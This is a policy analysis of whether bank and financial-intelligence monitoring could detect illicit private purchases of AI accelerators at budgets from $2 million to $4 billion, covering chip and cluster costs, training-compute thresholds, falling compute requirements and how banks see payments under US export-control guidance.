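# Can Financial Monitoring Detect Private Purchases of AI Chips? From a Few Million Dollars to Several Billion

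## The claim that large chip purchases are easy to detect

An accelerator is a chip that does the parallel arithmetic AI requires. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), and Nvidia makes most of those. Developers train and run AI models on clusters, which are sets of accelerators connected so that they can work on one task. Because chips differ in speed, analysts usually give a cluster's size in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100.

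Several proposals for governing AI depend on a government noticing when companies, universities or individuals buy accelerators. Some would have owners register any cluster above a certain size. Others would cap the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps of a training run. Enforcing either kind of rule requires a way to find the people who ignore it, and one suggestion is to monitor payments, because accelerators are expensive and buying them leaves financial records. How well this works presumably depends on the sum. Four reference budgets cover the relevant range: $2 million, $30 million, $400 million and $4 billion. The lowest is a routine equipment order for a mid-sized firm, and few private organisations could afford the highest.

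### What financial monitoring consists of

Banks and other payment firms must monitor their customers on the state's behalf. They start with know-your-customer checks, which establish who a customer is and what the customer does. For a company, the checks also identify the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it. This gives a bank some idea of what payments to expect. US institutions must then block the property of sanctioned persons and monitor transactions for suspicious activity, as Mondaq's *FinCEN, OFAC Intensify Efforts Targeting Mexican Cartel Money Laundering* describes. A bank that suspects that a transaction is illegal files a confidential suspicious activity report (SAR). In the United States, the report goes to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). Most countries have a similar office, known generally as a financial intelligence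 unit, which collects the reports and passes leads to investigators.

A SAR records that someone at a bank found a payment odd, but it may contain little about what the payment was for. FinCEN partly addresses this by telling institutions what to look for and which terms to include. Its September 2026 alert on investment-scam centres listed 16 warning signs and asked banks to put a set key term in their reports, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN Sounds The Alarm On Digital Asset Investment Scam Centers* (2026). Such terms help analysts find the reports later. For a study of human smuggling, FinCEN used a code that filers had included from an earlier alert to find 67,540 reports from 2023 to 2025, covering more than $4.9 billion, according to Mondaq's *Following The Money* (2026). Banks and other depository institutions filed about 3% of those reports, but their reports made up about 61% of the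 dollar value, and several individual reports mentioned transactions of more than $100 million.

So very large payments do appear in suspicious activity reports (SARs). But FinCEN had first created a code for human smuggling and worked out what it looks like in a customer's account.

### Lawful purchases and the rules that make some illicit

Buying AI chips, unlike paying a bribe, is usually legal. An American-owned company that buys ten thousand H100s for its own data centre in Ohio needs no export licence and has nothing to hide from its bank. "Detecting" a purchase therefore only has meaning when the purchase breaks a rule. That rule could be an export control, a sanction, or one of the proposed limits on unregistered clusters.

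Export controls are the most developed of these. Until November 2026, US law required a licence to send advanced GPUs to about 40 countries. It also required one for buyers anywhere in the world whose headquarters or ultimate parent company was in China, Macau or another restricted country, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and covers data centres in any country that rent out enough computing power to companies from the restricted countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a regulatory measure of chip speed. This equals about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch conversion cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips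 Abroad* (2026).

This makes it hard to judge from a payment whether a purchase is legal. Two orders for the same chips, from the same seller and at the same price, can differ in legality depending on who owns one of the buyer's customers. A purchase's status can also change later. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that chips already in a foreign data centre can come to need authorisation if the operator later starts serving a restricted customer. Even close scrutiny at the time of payment could not have found a breach in that case, because none had occurred.

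Sanctions are easier for a bank to check, because it can compare its customers' names with those on the sanctions list. This works as long as the listed name appears somewhere in the transaction.

The limits on unregistered clusters are only proposals so far. The strictest is in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which would require owners to register any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists this limit alongside those of other proposals, two of which would start licensing at roughly 100 and 1,000 H100s. If governments adopted the treaty, an unregistered purchase of 17 H100s, worth well under $2 million, would become a violation, and the monitor would be looking for purchases more than forty times smaller than those the new export rule concerns.

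### Who makes the claim, and how strongly

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists financial intelligence among ten ways to check that countries keep to an agreement on AI. Governments would require financial institutions to flag large or unusual purchases of specialised AI hardware, monitor payments to known chip manufacturers, and compare the financial data with customs records. The paper cites the SAR system as a precedent, giving the example of a report from the early 2010s that led to the discovery of an international bribery scheme and the seizure of more than $100 million. The example shows that one bank's suspicion can expose a large crime, but it is a somewhat distant model for chips, because a bank can find a bribe suspicious without knowing what anyone bought with it.

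Scher and Thiergart (2024) make a similar point in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a long catalogue from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They write that AI projects are very expensive and that covert ones "might leave a substantial money trail", and they suggest that intelligence agencies look at purchases of chips, raw materials and other data-centre components. They rate the feasibility of this as high, with less than a year of development needed. The entry is two sentences long and cites only Wasil and colleagues.

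*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) offers limited support for this claim. It describes six layers of verification, each meant to be sufficient on its own. The sixth is national intelligence, but the kinds it names are human, signals and cyber, not financial. "Financial audits", which check whether an organisation's cash flows add up, appear separately in a list of supplementary methods that the paper describes as either highly limited in scope or clearly circumventable. It notes that an organisation could forge the documents, though this would be harder where employees have a safe way to report forgery.

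Rahman (2026), another MIRI researcher, makes the boldest version of the claim. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* places financial and procurement intelligence under the same sixth layer and calls large-scale procurement "easily detectable when done by private entities in market economies". The purchases in question are about $441 million in one case and several billion dollars in another. The paper also estimates how much hardware would be enough to pass the training thresholds in three legal texts: $1.6 million for the draft treaty, $31 million for the European Union's AI Act, and $3.8 billion for California's SB 53.

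Read strictly, the claim covers only the two upper reference budgets, while two of the three thresholds lie near the two lower ones. Rahman could be right about $441 million without settling whether purchases of $2 million or $30 million are easy to detect.

Financial monitoring could also help governments most with small purchases. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites and power records can mostly reveal a data centre of 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding it, but that both methods get much worse below that size. A cluster that large costs hundreds of millions of dollars. For anything much cheaper, the building no longer reveals the purchase, and a monitor would have to rely on other evidence, such as payments.

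These passages alone are limited evidence for the claim. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found financial intelligence in only two, those of Wasil and colleagues and of Scher and Thiergart. Neither group tested the method on an actual chip purchase. Both, like Baker and colleagues, are mainly concerned with cheating by states. Private buyers might be easier to catch because they lack a state's resources, or harder because they are more likely to be small and one of thousands. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, proposes using financial intelligence more narrowly, to spot chip rentals or hiring by people and organisations that the authorities already consider high-risk. Checking a known suspect's accounts is much easier than finding an unknown suspect by searching everyone's payments.

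### When is a buyer private?

Rahman's claim is about "private entities", and most writers on the subject refer to "non-state actors". A workable definition of both terms is a company, criminal group, association or individual that does not act for a government. This definition is hard to apply in some cases, as three imaginary buyers illustrate.

The first case is a startup in which a state investment fund owns a third of the shares. Funding alone does not make it an arm of the state. It is a non-state actor if the founders choose the hardware for their own product, but not if an official tells them what to buy and for whom. The startup's bank would see the same payment in both cases, and a well-known public investor probably makes the payment look safer because it explains where the money came from. The US export rules avoid this problem by using the buyer's headquarters and ultimate parent,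 which a bank or seller can check. But these criteria do not separate state from non-state buyers. A privately owned games studio in Shenzhen needs a licence, while a state-backed startup in an unrestricted country may not.

Conversely, a broker who buys chips for a foreign army is making a state purchase under the definition, even if the paperwork looks private. A monitor learns this only after identifying the real buyer, which is most of the work. The claim that private purchases are easy to detect is therefore little help in predicting which cases will be easy.

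A criminal group that pays officials to leave it alone also counts as non-state, because it acts for itself. Criminal groups can handle large sums. About $12.7 billion in activity with suspected links to investment scams passed through the US financial system between September 2023 and December 2025, according to FinCEN figures in National Law Review's *FinCEN’s $13 Billion Scam Center Alert* (2026). If officials protect the group, its local bank may file no reports, or the local financial intelligence unit may not act on them. Rahman perhaps meant the phrase "in market economies" to exclude such places, but a country can have both open markets and bribable officials. The seller's bank, in another country, may then be the only institution that can see the payment and has a reason to report it.

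The definition is still worth keeping, but it predicts detectability less well than two simpler facts about a purchase: who gives the orders, and whether the government that supervises the buyer's bank would act on a report.

### The argument in five premises

None of these authors sets the argument out in full. Pieced together from their remarks, it needs something like the following:

1. Dangerous capability needs a large budget.
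2. The money passes through institutions that must report, and they can tell what it buys.
3. A monitor can establish the real buyer and the total.
4. The purchase stands out from lawful ones.
5. The alarm comes in time.

The budget premise determines how large a purchase the monitor has to look for. The other four premises concern the stages of detection. Someone has to flag the purchase, recognise that it is for accelerators, identify the real buyer, and act in time. Detection fails if any stage fails. If each stage succeeded 90% of the time, given success at the one before, about 66% of illicit purchases would be caught in time (0.9 to the fourth power). At 70% per stage, the figure drops to 24%.

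Larger purchases are more likely to be flagged, partly because they tend to involve more payments. A $400 million purchase is unlikely to be a single payment. If it consists of fifty payments, and banks flag only 2% of payments of that kind, the chance of at least one flag is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. This is probably the best argument for the claim at the upper budgets. But the flag would be on a payment of $8 million, which would look like an $8 million purchase until someone added up the other payments.

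Of the five premises, the one about budgets is the most likely to weaken over time. Proposals differ on how much training compute is dangerous, and the strict caps that Koopmanschap and Barten tabulate range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Whatever the right threshold is now, better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so a budget that is too small this year may be enough in a few years. Some important research already needs little compute. Scher cites a finding that around half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less than 8 H100-equivalents to develop, and considers clusters of that size "effectively undetectable". The claim about $400 million purchases could therefore stay true but matter less each year.

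Wasil and colleagues want banks to flag purchases of AI hardware simply because they are large or unusual. This implicitly assumes a change in the law, because banks' current duty is to report suspected law-breaking, and a large lawful order gives no grounds for suspicion. The proposal also assumes that a bank can tell a payment for accelerators from a payment for something else.

Wasil and colleagues themselves name shell companies, firms with no real business that exist to hold or move money or goods, as the weak point in identifying the real buyer and the total purchased. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI, without any financial data, has matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million are in Chinese hands and 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller known firms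 and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these and would leave something like a million chips without a known owner. This is impressive for a count that relies on public information, but a million chips would fill more than 60,000 clusters of 16, so the result is reassuring mainly about the largest owners.

A large chip purchase stands out only if few lawful purchases resemble it. Koopmanschap and Barten quote a 2023 estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide have a power capacity above 0.1 megawatts, about what 100 H100s draw. Many of their operators have no interest in AI, but any of them could place an order on that scale without surprising its bank. The estimate also predates most of the boom in AI spending.

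Wasil and colleagues ask for warning that is "early and reliable", and by early they mean before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage. Financial enforcers have often been willing to wait longer. FinCEN found that Huione Group, a Cambodian conglomerate, laundered at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025. It issued the final rule that cut Huione off from the US financial system in October 2025, about four years after the first of those transactions. The sum equals the largest reference budget, but the comparison is rough, since FinCEN may have known a good deal long before it acted, and a stream of criminal proceeds is not a hardware order. A late alarm is still useful for stolen or laundered money, because the authorities can seize what is left. Seizing a cluster after four years would recover some ageing chips, but the owner could already have copied the models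 trained on them to other places.

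## What each budget buys

The argument's first premise is that dangerous capability needs a large budget. Testing this requires converting dollars to chips, and chips to the size of model they can train in a given time. Both conversions depend on prices and methods that are changing quickly.

### From a chip to a cluster

An accelerator is of little use by itself. It usually sits in a server with seven others, along with ordinary processors, memory and fast links between the chips, and a large training run needs more equipment to connect the servers. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) compared the launch prices of three Nvidia chips with those of Nvidia's eight-chip servers and found that a server costs about 1.64 times as much as its accelerators. They also took networking between servers to be 19% of a cluster's hardware cost, which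 multiplies the price of the servers by about 1.23 (1 ÷ 0.81).

At $25,000 for an H100, an installed chip therefore costs $25,000 × 1.64 × 1.23, or about $50,400.

| Budget | H100s installed | Power | Time to 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 40 | 0.04 MW | 290 days |
| $30 million | 600 | 0.6 MW | 20 days |
| $400 million | 7,900 | 8 MW | 1.5 days |
| $4 billion | 79,000 | 79 MW | 3.5 hours |

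The power figures assume 1 kilowatt per H100, in line with Koopmanschap and Barten, and are probably somewhat low once cooling is included.

The last column gives the training time, calculated by dividing 10²⁴ operations, a threshold in one proposed treaty, by the chips' combined speed. The calculation assumes that an H100 does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, about half its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also assumes half of peak speed when it estimates the cost of training runs. A developer who trains in 16-bit arithmetic, which is more precise but slower, can expect the times to at least double.

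### The same budgets at late-2026 prices

A buyer in late 2026 would face a different market. According to *Доходность выше, чем у Bitcoin* (MPAK, 2026), a Russian report on resale prices, Nvidia has almost stopped selling its newest accelerators separately and mostly offers complete systems costing millions of dollars. The current system is the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin chips. Morgan Stanley estimates that it costs large cloud companies about $7.8 million, compared with about $4 million for the previous generation (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%*, 2026). Bernstein estimates the cost at $9.1 million (Bu, *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*, 2026).

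Memory accounts for much of the gap between the two estimates. Morgan Stanley allows about $2 million a rack for it, already more than five times the amount for the previous generation. Bernstein allows $3.2 million for memory and storage, because it expects the price of the fast memory attached to the chips to rise from $16.60 a gigabyte to about $53 by 2027. Both banks price the 72 accelerators at $55,000 each, or $3.96 million in total. The rack thus costs 2.0 to 2.3 times as much as its accelerators, which still fits Cottier and colleagues' rule of thumb that a cluster costs about twice as much as its chips.

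Bernstein also rates the new rack at 3.5 times the speed of its predecessor, with 2,520 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. An H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁵ by the same generous measure, so a rack equals about 630 H100s and costs about $14,400 per H100-equivalent. These are peak speeds, and the advantage in real training is probably smaller.

Used chips are the other option. MPAK cites figures from the data firm Silicon Data showing that the H100 has lost less than half its price in four years. If a whole used cluster sold for half its original price, each budget would buy twice as many H100s as it would new, so the used-chip column below is roughly an upper limit.

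| Budget | Used H100s, at most | Whole Rubin racks | H100-equivalents in the racks | Power of the racks | Time to 10²⁴ on the racks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 80 | 0 | – | – | – |
| $30 million | 1,200 | 3 | 1,900 | 0.7 MW | 6 days |
| $400 million | 16,000 | 43 | 27,000 | 9.5 MW | 10 hours |
| $4 billion | 159,000 | 439 | 277,000 | 97 MW | 1 hour |

All of this assumes the buyer already has somewhere to put the hardware. By Bernstein's figures, a buyer who also had to pay for the building and its electrical equipment would get about a third fewer racks.

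The $2 million buyer cannot afford even one of the new racks, and the minimum purchase is growing. The next version, Rubin Ultra, is estimated to cost $21 million per rack (Mujtaba, 2026), which would use up most of the $30 million budget. Small buyers will therefore probably buy older or second-hand chips from sellers other than Nvidia's main distributors. That market may grow. Compute Exchange (2026), which opened a marketplace for used accelerators in July, reports requests ranging from hundreds to tens of thousands of chips, but these are not sales, and the company has an interest in making the market look busy.

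The two tables show about the same power draw at each budget, but the Rubin racks do more than three times as much computing as the H100s. Someone estimating a cluster's computing capacity from its electricity use could therefore be wrong by a factor of three or more unless they knew which chips it contained.

These are prices for lawful buyers. Buyers barred by export controls may get much less for their money. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that five-year-old servers with A100s, the chip before the H100, tripled in price to as much as $82,000.

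A buyer could also rent chips instead of buying them. A run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 278,000 H100-hours at the speed assumed above. Renting an H100 cost close to $3 an hour in August 2026, according to *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), so the run would cost around $800,000. That is less than half the lowest reference budget, and there would be no chip purchase to detect, though the cloud company would have its own record of the customer.

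### What the thresholds would catch

The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need neither. The ban's threshold is low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models from 2025 that anyone can download, took roughly four and five times that much computation. The drafters argue for caution because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous capabilities.

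These thresholds help explain the treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, giving inspectors a reasonable chance of finding them, but only about a week to reach 10²². An owner within the limit can therefore still carry out runs that are supposed to have approval.

The drafters put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. If this covers only the chips, servers and networking would bring the total to between $800,000 and $1 million. The $2 million budget buys two and a half times the permitted number.

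How much money a given training run requires depends heavily on the buyer's patience. The cost of the hardware is

budget = operations × cost per chip ÷ (speed per chip × time).

Performing 10²⁴ operations in a year takes 32 H100s, which cost $1.6 million, matching Rahman's figure for the treaty. Reaching 10²⁶ operations in a year would take about 3,200 H100s, costing about $160 million, or in theory five or six Rubin racks, costing about $50 million. Rahman's figure for California's SB 53, which uses the 10²⁶ threshold, is $3.8 billion. Rahman presumably assumes a much faster or less efficient run, but a monitor could not safely assume that the buyer wants to finish quickly.

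Most Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new performance records. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes this disclosure to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer. The $400 million cluster of H100s would perform 10²⁶ operations in about five months, and Rubin racks bought for the same amount would take about six weeks. A budget a tenth the size of the largest one considered here could therefore supply the computation needed to train a 2026 frontier model.

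Anthropic now thinks the 10²⁶ threshold is too high. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish says that some of its 2026 models were well below it, and that since June the company has recommended regulating large developers' models from 10²⁵ operations, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* (2026). The $30 million cluster of H100s would take about six and a half months to reach that lower threshold.

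Published training costs can understate the cost of buying the hardware. Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick, whom Willison (2025) quotes, that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Figures like this usually cover only the time the run uses the hardware, whereas a monitor would see the full purchase price. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's final training run cost $40 million in hardware use and energy, but that the hardware cost about $800 million to buy.

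### How quickly the required budget falls

So far the target has been a fixed number of operations, but the number needed for a given capability falls as algorithms improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, and then related a model's capability *C* to its training computation *F*:

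*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

*k* measures how much capability improves as computation grows, and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the computation needed for the same capability falls by a factor of exp(Δ*b*/*k*). With the central values of 0.297 for Δ*b* and 0.168 for *k*, that factor is about six.

That figure is quite uncertain. Estimating *k* requires groups of models that differ in size but share a training recipe, and the researchers had only three, all from Meta's Llama series. The newest group implies a twentyfold fall each year. The researchers are suspicious of that result but found no strong reason to drop it. The full range is from no improvement to fiftyfold.

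Chips also improve. Cottier and colleagues use a rate of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, so a dollar buys about 1.38 times as much computing each year. Together with the sixfold gain, this divides the required budget by about 8.3 annually. Something that costs $400 million now would cost $48 million in a year, about $6 million in two years, and $2 million in two and a half.

| Algorithmic gain per year | Chip gain per year | Time for $400 million to fall to $2 million |
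|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | 1.38-fold | 2.5 years |
| 6-fold | none | 3 years |
| 3-fold | 1.3-fold | 3.9 years |
| 1.5-fold | 1.06-fold | 11 years |

The threefold and 1.3-fold rates that Scher and Thiergart use are older estimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold for algorithms. More recent evidence suggests that the true rate may be higher. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the evaluation group METR found that capabilities at Anthropic have been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. This makes the low end of the range harder to believe, though it does not translate directly into a rate of algorithmic progress.

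The chip gain is currently the more doubtful input. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* (2026) reports that rents rose 35% for the H100 and 120% for the newer B200 between January and October 2026. Even so, at Bernstein's price, a Rubin rack gives about one and a half times as much computing per dollar as its predecessor. But getting that improvement takes $9 million, and the $2 million buyer can only get older chips, which are becoming more expensive. Assuming no chip gain adds only about half a year, though, because algorithms account for most of the fall.

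The bottom row of the table shows what restrictions might achieve. The draft treaty would prohibit both large training runs and research that makes training more efficient. If such rules held algorithmic gains to 50% a year and chip gains to 6%, the fall from $400 million to $2 million would take about 11 years. Both rates are illustrative. The treaty's drafters also point out that progress can come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Another advance of that size would bring $400 million down to about $56 million at once, possibly with little warning.

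The drafters apply the same threefold rate to the cluster limit and conclude that the size of cluster worth monitoring falls by two-thirds every year. Sixteen H100-equivalents would become about five after one year and fewer than two after another. A scheme that registers clusters in stages would also have to keep extending to smaller clusters, and the drafters worry that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. Banks could not plausibly look for purchases that small.

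Some buyers benefit from the fall sooner than others. AI companies keep many of their methods secret, and McCandlish says that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. An outsider who relies on published research would use older methods, so the $2 million date would come later for them. How much later depends on how quickly the secret methods leak or others rediscover them.

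### Staff, data and experiments

Buying a cluster, at any of these budgets, is not enough to produce a frontier model. Cottier and colleagues found that research staff, including their shares in the company, accounted for 29% to 49% of the development costs of GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. They also estimate that experiments, failed attempts and evaluation bring a project's total computation to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final training run. They do not include the cost of acquiring training data.

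Experiments delay small buyers the most. With experiments included, the $2 million cluster would need between one and three years instead of 290 days, while the $400 million cluster would still finish within a week. A three-year project gives a monitor much more time to detect it, and the buyer might do better to wait for more efficient methods.

Money does not guarantee competence either. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Second Thoughts, 2026) describes building a cutting-edge model as a multi-billion-dollar undertaking that only five companies have been able to afford, three of them without success. If companies with that much money and staff can fail, a criminal group with $400 million of smuggled chips would probably fail too, at least if it were trying to build the best model in the world.

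Matching what others have already done takes fewer people and less computing. GPT-3 had 25 listed contributors, and a buyer today could start from a downloadable model instead of training one from scratch. The premise therefore holds fairly well for anyone trying to advance the frontier, but it is much weaker for anyone trying to reach a fixed level of capability, and the legal thresholds are also fixed. If frontier models have already passed the dangerous level, the required budget may fall below $30 million within a year or two, even including staff. Spending on staff and data gives a monitor more payments to trace, but salaries and data licences look much the same at any software company.

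## What banks can learn from a payment

The argument's second premise is that the money passes through institutions that must report, and that those institutions can tell what it buys. The first claim is mostly sound, since companies that spend $2 million or more on servers nearly always pay through a bank. The second is much weaker, because a bank can process a payment correctly without knowing anything about the goods.

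### One payment, three banks

Suppose a company in Malaysia orders six eight-chip H100 servers from a reseller in Taiwan and pays in US dollars. At the prices used earlier, a server costs about $328,000 (8 × $25,000 × 1.64), so six cost about $1.97 million. If the two companies' banks have no accounts with each other, the dollars go through a correspondent bank, probably in New York, which holds accounts for other banks and moves money between them.

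The payment message contains both companies' names and account numbers, their banks, the amount and the date. It also has a short free-text field, where the buyer's finance department will usually put an invoice number so the seller can match the payment to the order, and nobody in the transaction needs the message to say that the order is for H100s.

The buyer's bank has the best chance of noticing an unusual payment. It should have a know-your-customer file and years of account history, and it can call the customer and ask for the invoice. A $1.97 million payment to a server reseller looks normal if the file describes a cloud-computing firm, but the bank should question it if the file describes a furniture importer.

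The correspondent bank in New York has little information beyond the payment message. According to the U.S. Treasury's *2026 National Proliferation Financing Risk Assessment* (2026), correspondent banks do not generally check the customers of the banks they serve. The New York bank can compare both companies' names with sanctions lists, and it may notice a pattern if the same names keep appearing. But it has no file on the buyer, so it cannot tell whether the payment is unusual for that company. In this example, it is also the only one of the three banks in the United States, whose export rules the purchase may violate.

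The reseller's bank knows that its customer sells servers and expects it to receive large payments from companies the bank has never heard of. The bank may have a copy of the invoice if it lends the reseller money against unpaid invoices. Otherwise, the payment looks to the bank like any other the reseller receives.

The payee's name is often the best clue to what was bought. Wasil and colleagues rely on this when they suggest monitoring payments to known chip manufacturers. Such monitoring would probably detect buyers who pay Nvidia or a large server maker directly, but it would miss many smaller buyers, who are more likely to use other sellers. A general reseller also sells storage, laptops and software licences, and $1.97 million could pay for any of them. None of the three banks necessarily knows where the reseller will deliver the servers.

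Collecting more payment messages would not help much with this. US institutions must keep records of transfers of $3,000 or more and pass identifying details along the chain of banks, a requirement known as the Travel Rule. EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026) reports that regulators have dropped a 2020 plan to lower both thresholds to $250 for cross-border transfers. The lowest reference budget is already more than 600 times the current threshold. The plan would have added many small payments to the records, but no descriptions of the goods being bought.

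### When the bank sees the paperwork

Banks learn much more when they finance the trade. Under a letter of credit, the buyer's bank promises to pay the seller once the seller presents documents, typically an invoice and proof of shipment. Bank staff compare these with the agreed terms before releasing the money, so they see a description of the goods, the quantity and the recipient's name. According to a joint notice, *FinCEN and the U.S. Department of Commerce’s Bureau of Industry and Security* (2023), a bank directly involved in trade finance may also have contracts, export documents and end-use certificates, in which a buyer states what the goods are for. FinCEN issued the notice with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces most US export controls. If the Malaysian company had used a letter of credit and the invoice listed 48 H100s,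 its bank would have had enough information to recognise the purchase.

Most trade is instead done on open account, where the seller ships the goods with an invoice and the buyer pays later, often after 30 to 90 days. The bank sees only the payment. Trade bankers' usual rule of thumb is that open account makes up around 80% of world trade. A seller who distrusts a new customer may ask for payment in advance, but this gives the bank no more documents. Since the buyer and seller choose the method, a monitor cannot count on a bank having any paperwork.

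The paperwork may also be false. In 2020, Indian customs seized a ship bound for Pakistan whose documents misdescribed the cargo, according to *Complex Proliferation Financing and Sanctions Evasion Schemes* (2025) by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets global standards against money laundering. Investigators identified the cargo as autoclaves usable in making missile motors. The bill of lading, the carrier's receipt for the cargo, still helped link the importer to Pakistan's missile programme. A bank with the same papers would have had a useful lead on the buyer but a wrong description of the goods, and it could not have inspected the cargo to find out which information was accurate.

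The method of payment also affects when a bank could flag a purchase. If the buyer pays in advance, a suspicious bank might stop the purchase before the chips leave the warehouse. On open account, the buyer pays after delivery, so the servers may have been running for weeks before the bank sees a payment.

### What a US bank has to report

A US bank must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) when it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a transaction involves money from crime, is meant to evade the reporting rules, has no apparent lawful purpose, or uses the bank to facilitate a crime. FinCEN and the Bureau of Industry and Security state that the last ground includes evading export controls. It is the important one for chips because the buyer's money may be entirely legitimate.

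The amounts involved are always large enough for a bank to report, but an ordinary purchase gives the bank no reason for suspicion. The thresholds for reporting suspicious activity are $5,000 or $25,000, depending on the suspected offence and whether the bank can identify a suspect, with no minimum for abuse by the bank's own insiders, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*. Even the higher threshold is one-eightieth of the lowest reference budget.

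A bank must report any cash transaction above $10,000, whether or not it is suspicious. A monitor of chip purchases would want this kind of automatic report for wires, but the rule does not cover them. If a company wires $400 million to a server maker, the bank reports it only if a person or program at the bank flags it as suspicious.

A bank must file a SAR within 30 calendar days of detecting facts that may justify one, and it could detect them well after the payment. FDIC rules, which apply to many smaller US banks, allow another 30 days if the bank has not identified a suspect. If a violation is still going on, the bank must also telephone law enforcement immediately.

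A larger purchase is more likely to attract attention, but these delays leave investigators less time to act before the buyer finishes a run. Suppose two buyers pay 60 days after delivery, and their banks become suspicious at once but take the full 60 days to report. The reports then arrive four months after the servers. If both buyers installed their H100s immediately, the one with a $2 million budget would be about 40% of the way through a run of 10²⁴ operations, which an investigator could still interrupt, while the one with $30 million would have finished six such runs. This is close to the worst case, since a bank can file sooner and many sellers want payment before delivery.

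### What export-control officials ask of banks

The joint notice of November 2023 was meant to give banks something specific to look for. It created a key term, "FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT", for banks to include in any SAR about suspected export-control evasion, except in cases involving Russia, which already had their own term. It also lists technologies that deserve scrutiny, including AI chips and GPUs. Banks are also asked to review "available commodity descriptions", but in an open-account purchase they often have no description to review.

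A bank could spot about four of the notice's 13 warning signs from payments alone: a name resembling one on a restricted list, a payer in a known transshipment point, an open-account payment linked to such a place, and a last-minute change of route. Three more require some research into a named company, such as whether it has a website or shares an address with a listed firm. The other six depend on trade documents, answers from the customer or knowledge of the goods. They include the two that would probably be most useful for detecting a chip purchase: the item does not fit the buyer's line of business, and the buyer is paying well over the market price.

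Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2024) then set out what banks risk if they ignore such signs. It rests on General Prohibition 10, which bars anyone from financing or otherwise servicing an item covered by US export controls while knowing that a violation has occurred, is about to occur or is intended in connection with it. The rule applies to banks anywhere in the world, so it would bind the Malaysian buyer's bank too. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and BIS can infer it from a bank's conscious disregard of the facts, so a bank cannot protect itself by refusing to look. But a bank that has no reason to think about the goods does not have such knowledge, and BIS accepts that exporters generally know more than banks about whether an item is controlled.

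BIS recommends that banks check their customers, and where appropriate their customers' customers, against its restricted lists. For cross-border payments that probably relate to exports, it also wants banks to screen the names they already have against the most serious of these lists before the money moves. BIS does not expect banks to ask for more names just for this screening. It also does not expect them to look for the wider warning signs in real time, since they will usually lack the information to judge each transaction.

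Most of the checking therefore happens after the payment. If a bank finds one of four especially serious signs and cannot explain it, BIS recommends refusing further transactions with the parties. The signs are a refusal to give details, a match with a restricted list, an address shared with a listed party or flagged by BIS, and a sudden change in payment routing. All four concern the parties or the route of the money, so a bank can apply them without knowing anything about the goods. They give little protection against a purchase made in a single payment, but they could be quite effective against the $400 million purchase in fifty instalments considered earlier, since a bank that became suspicious after the fifth instalment could block the remaining forty-five.

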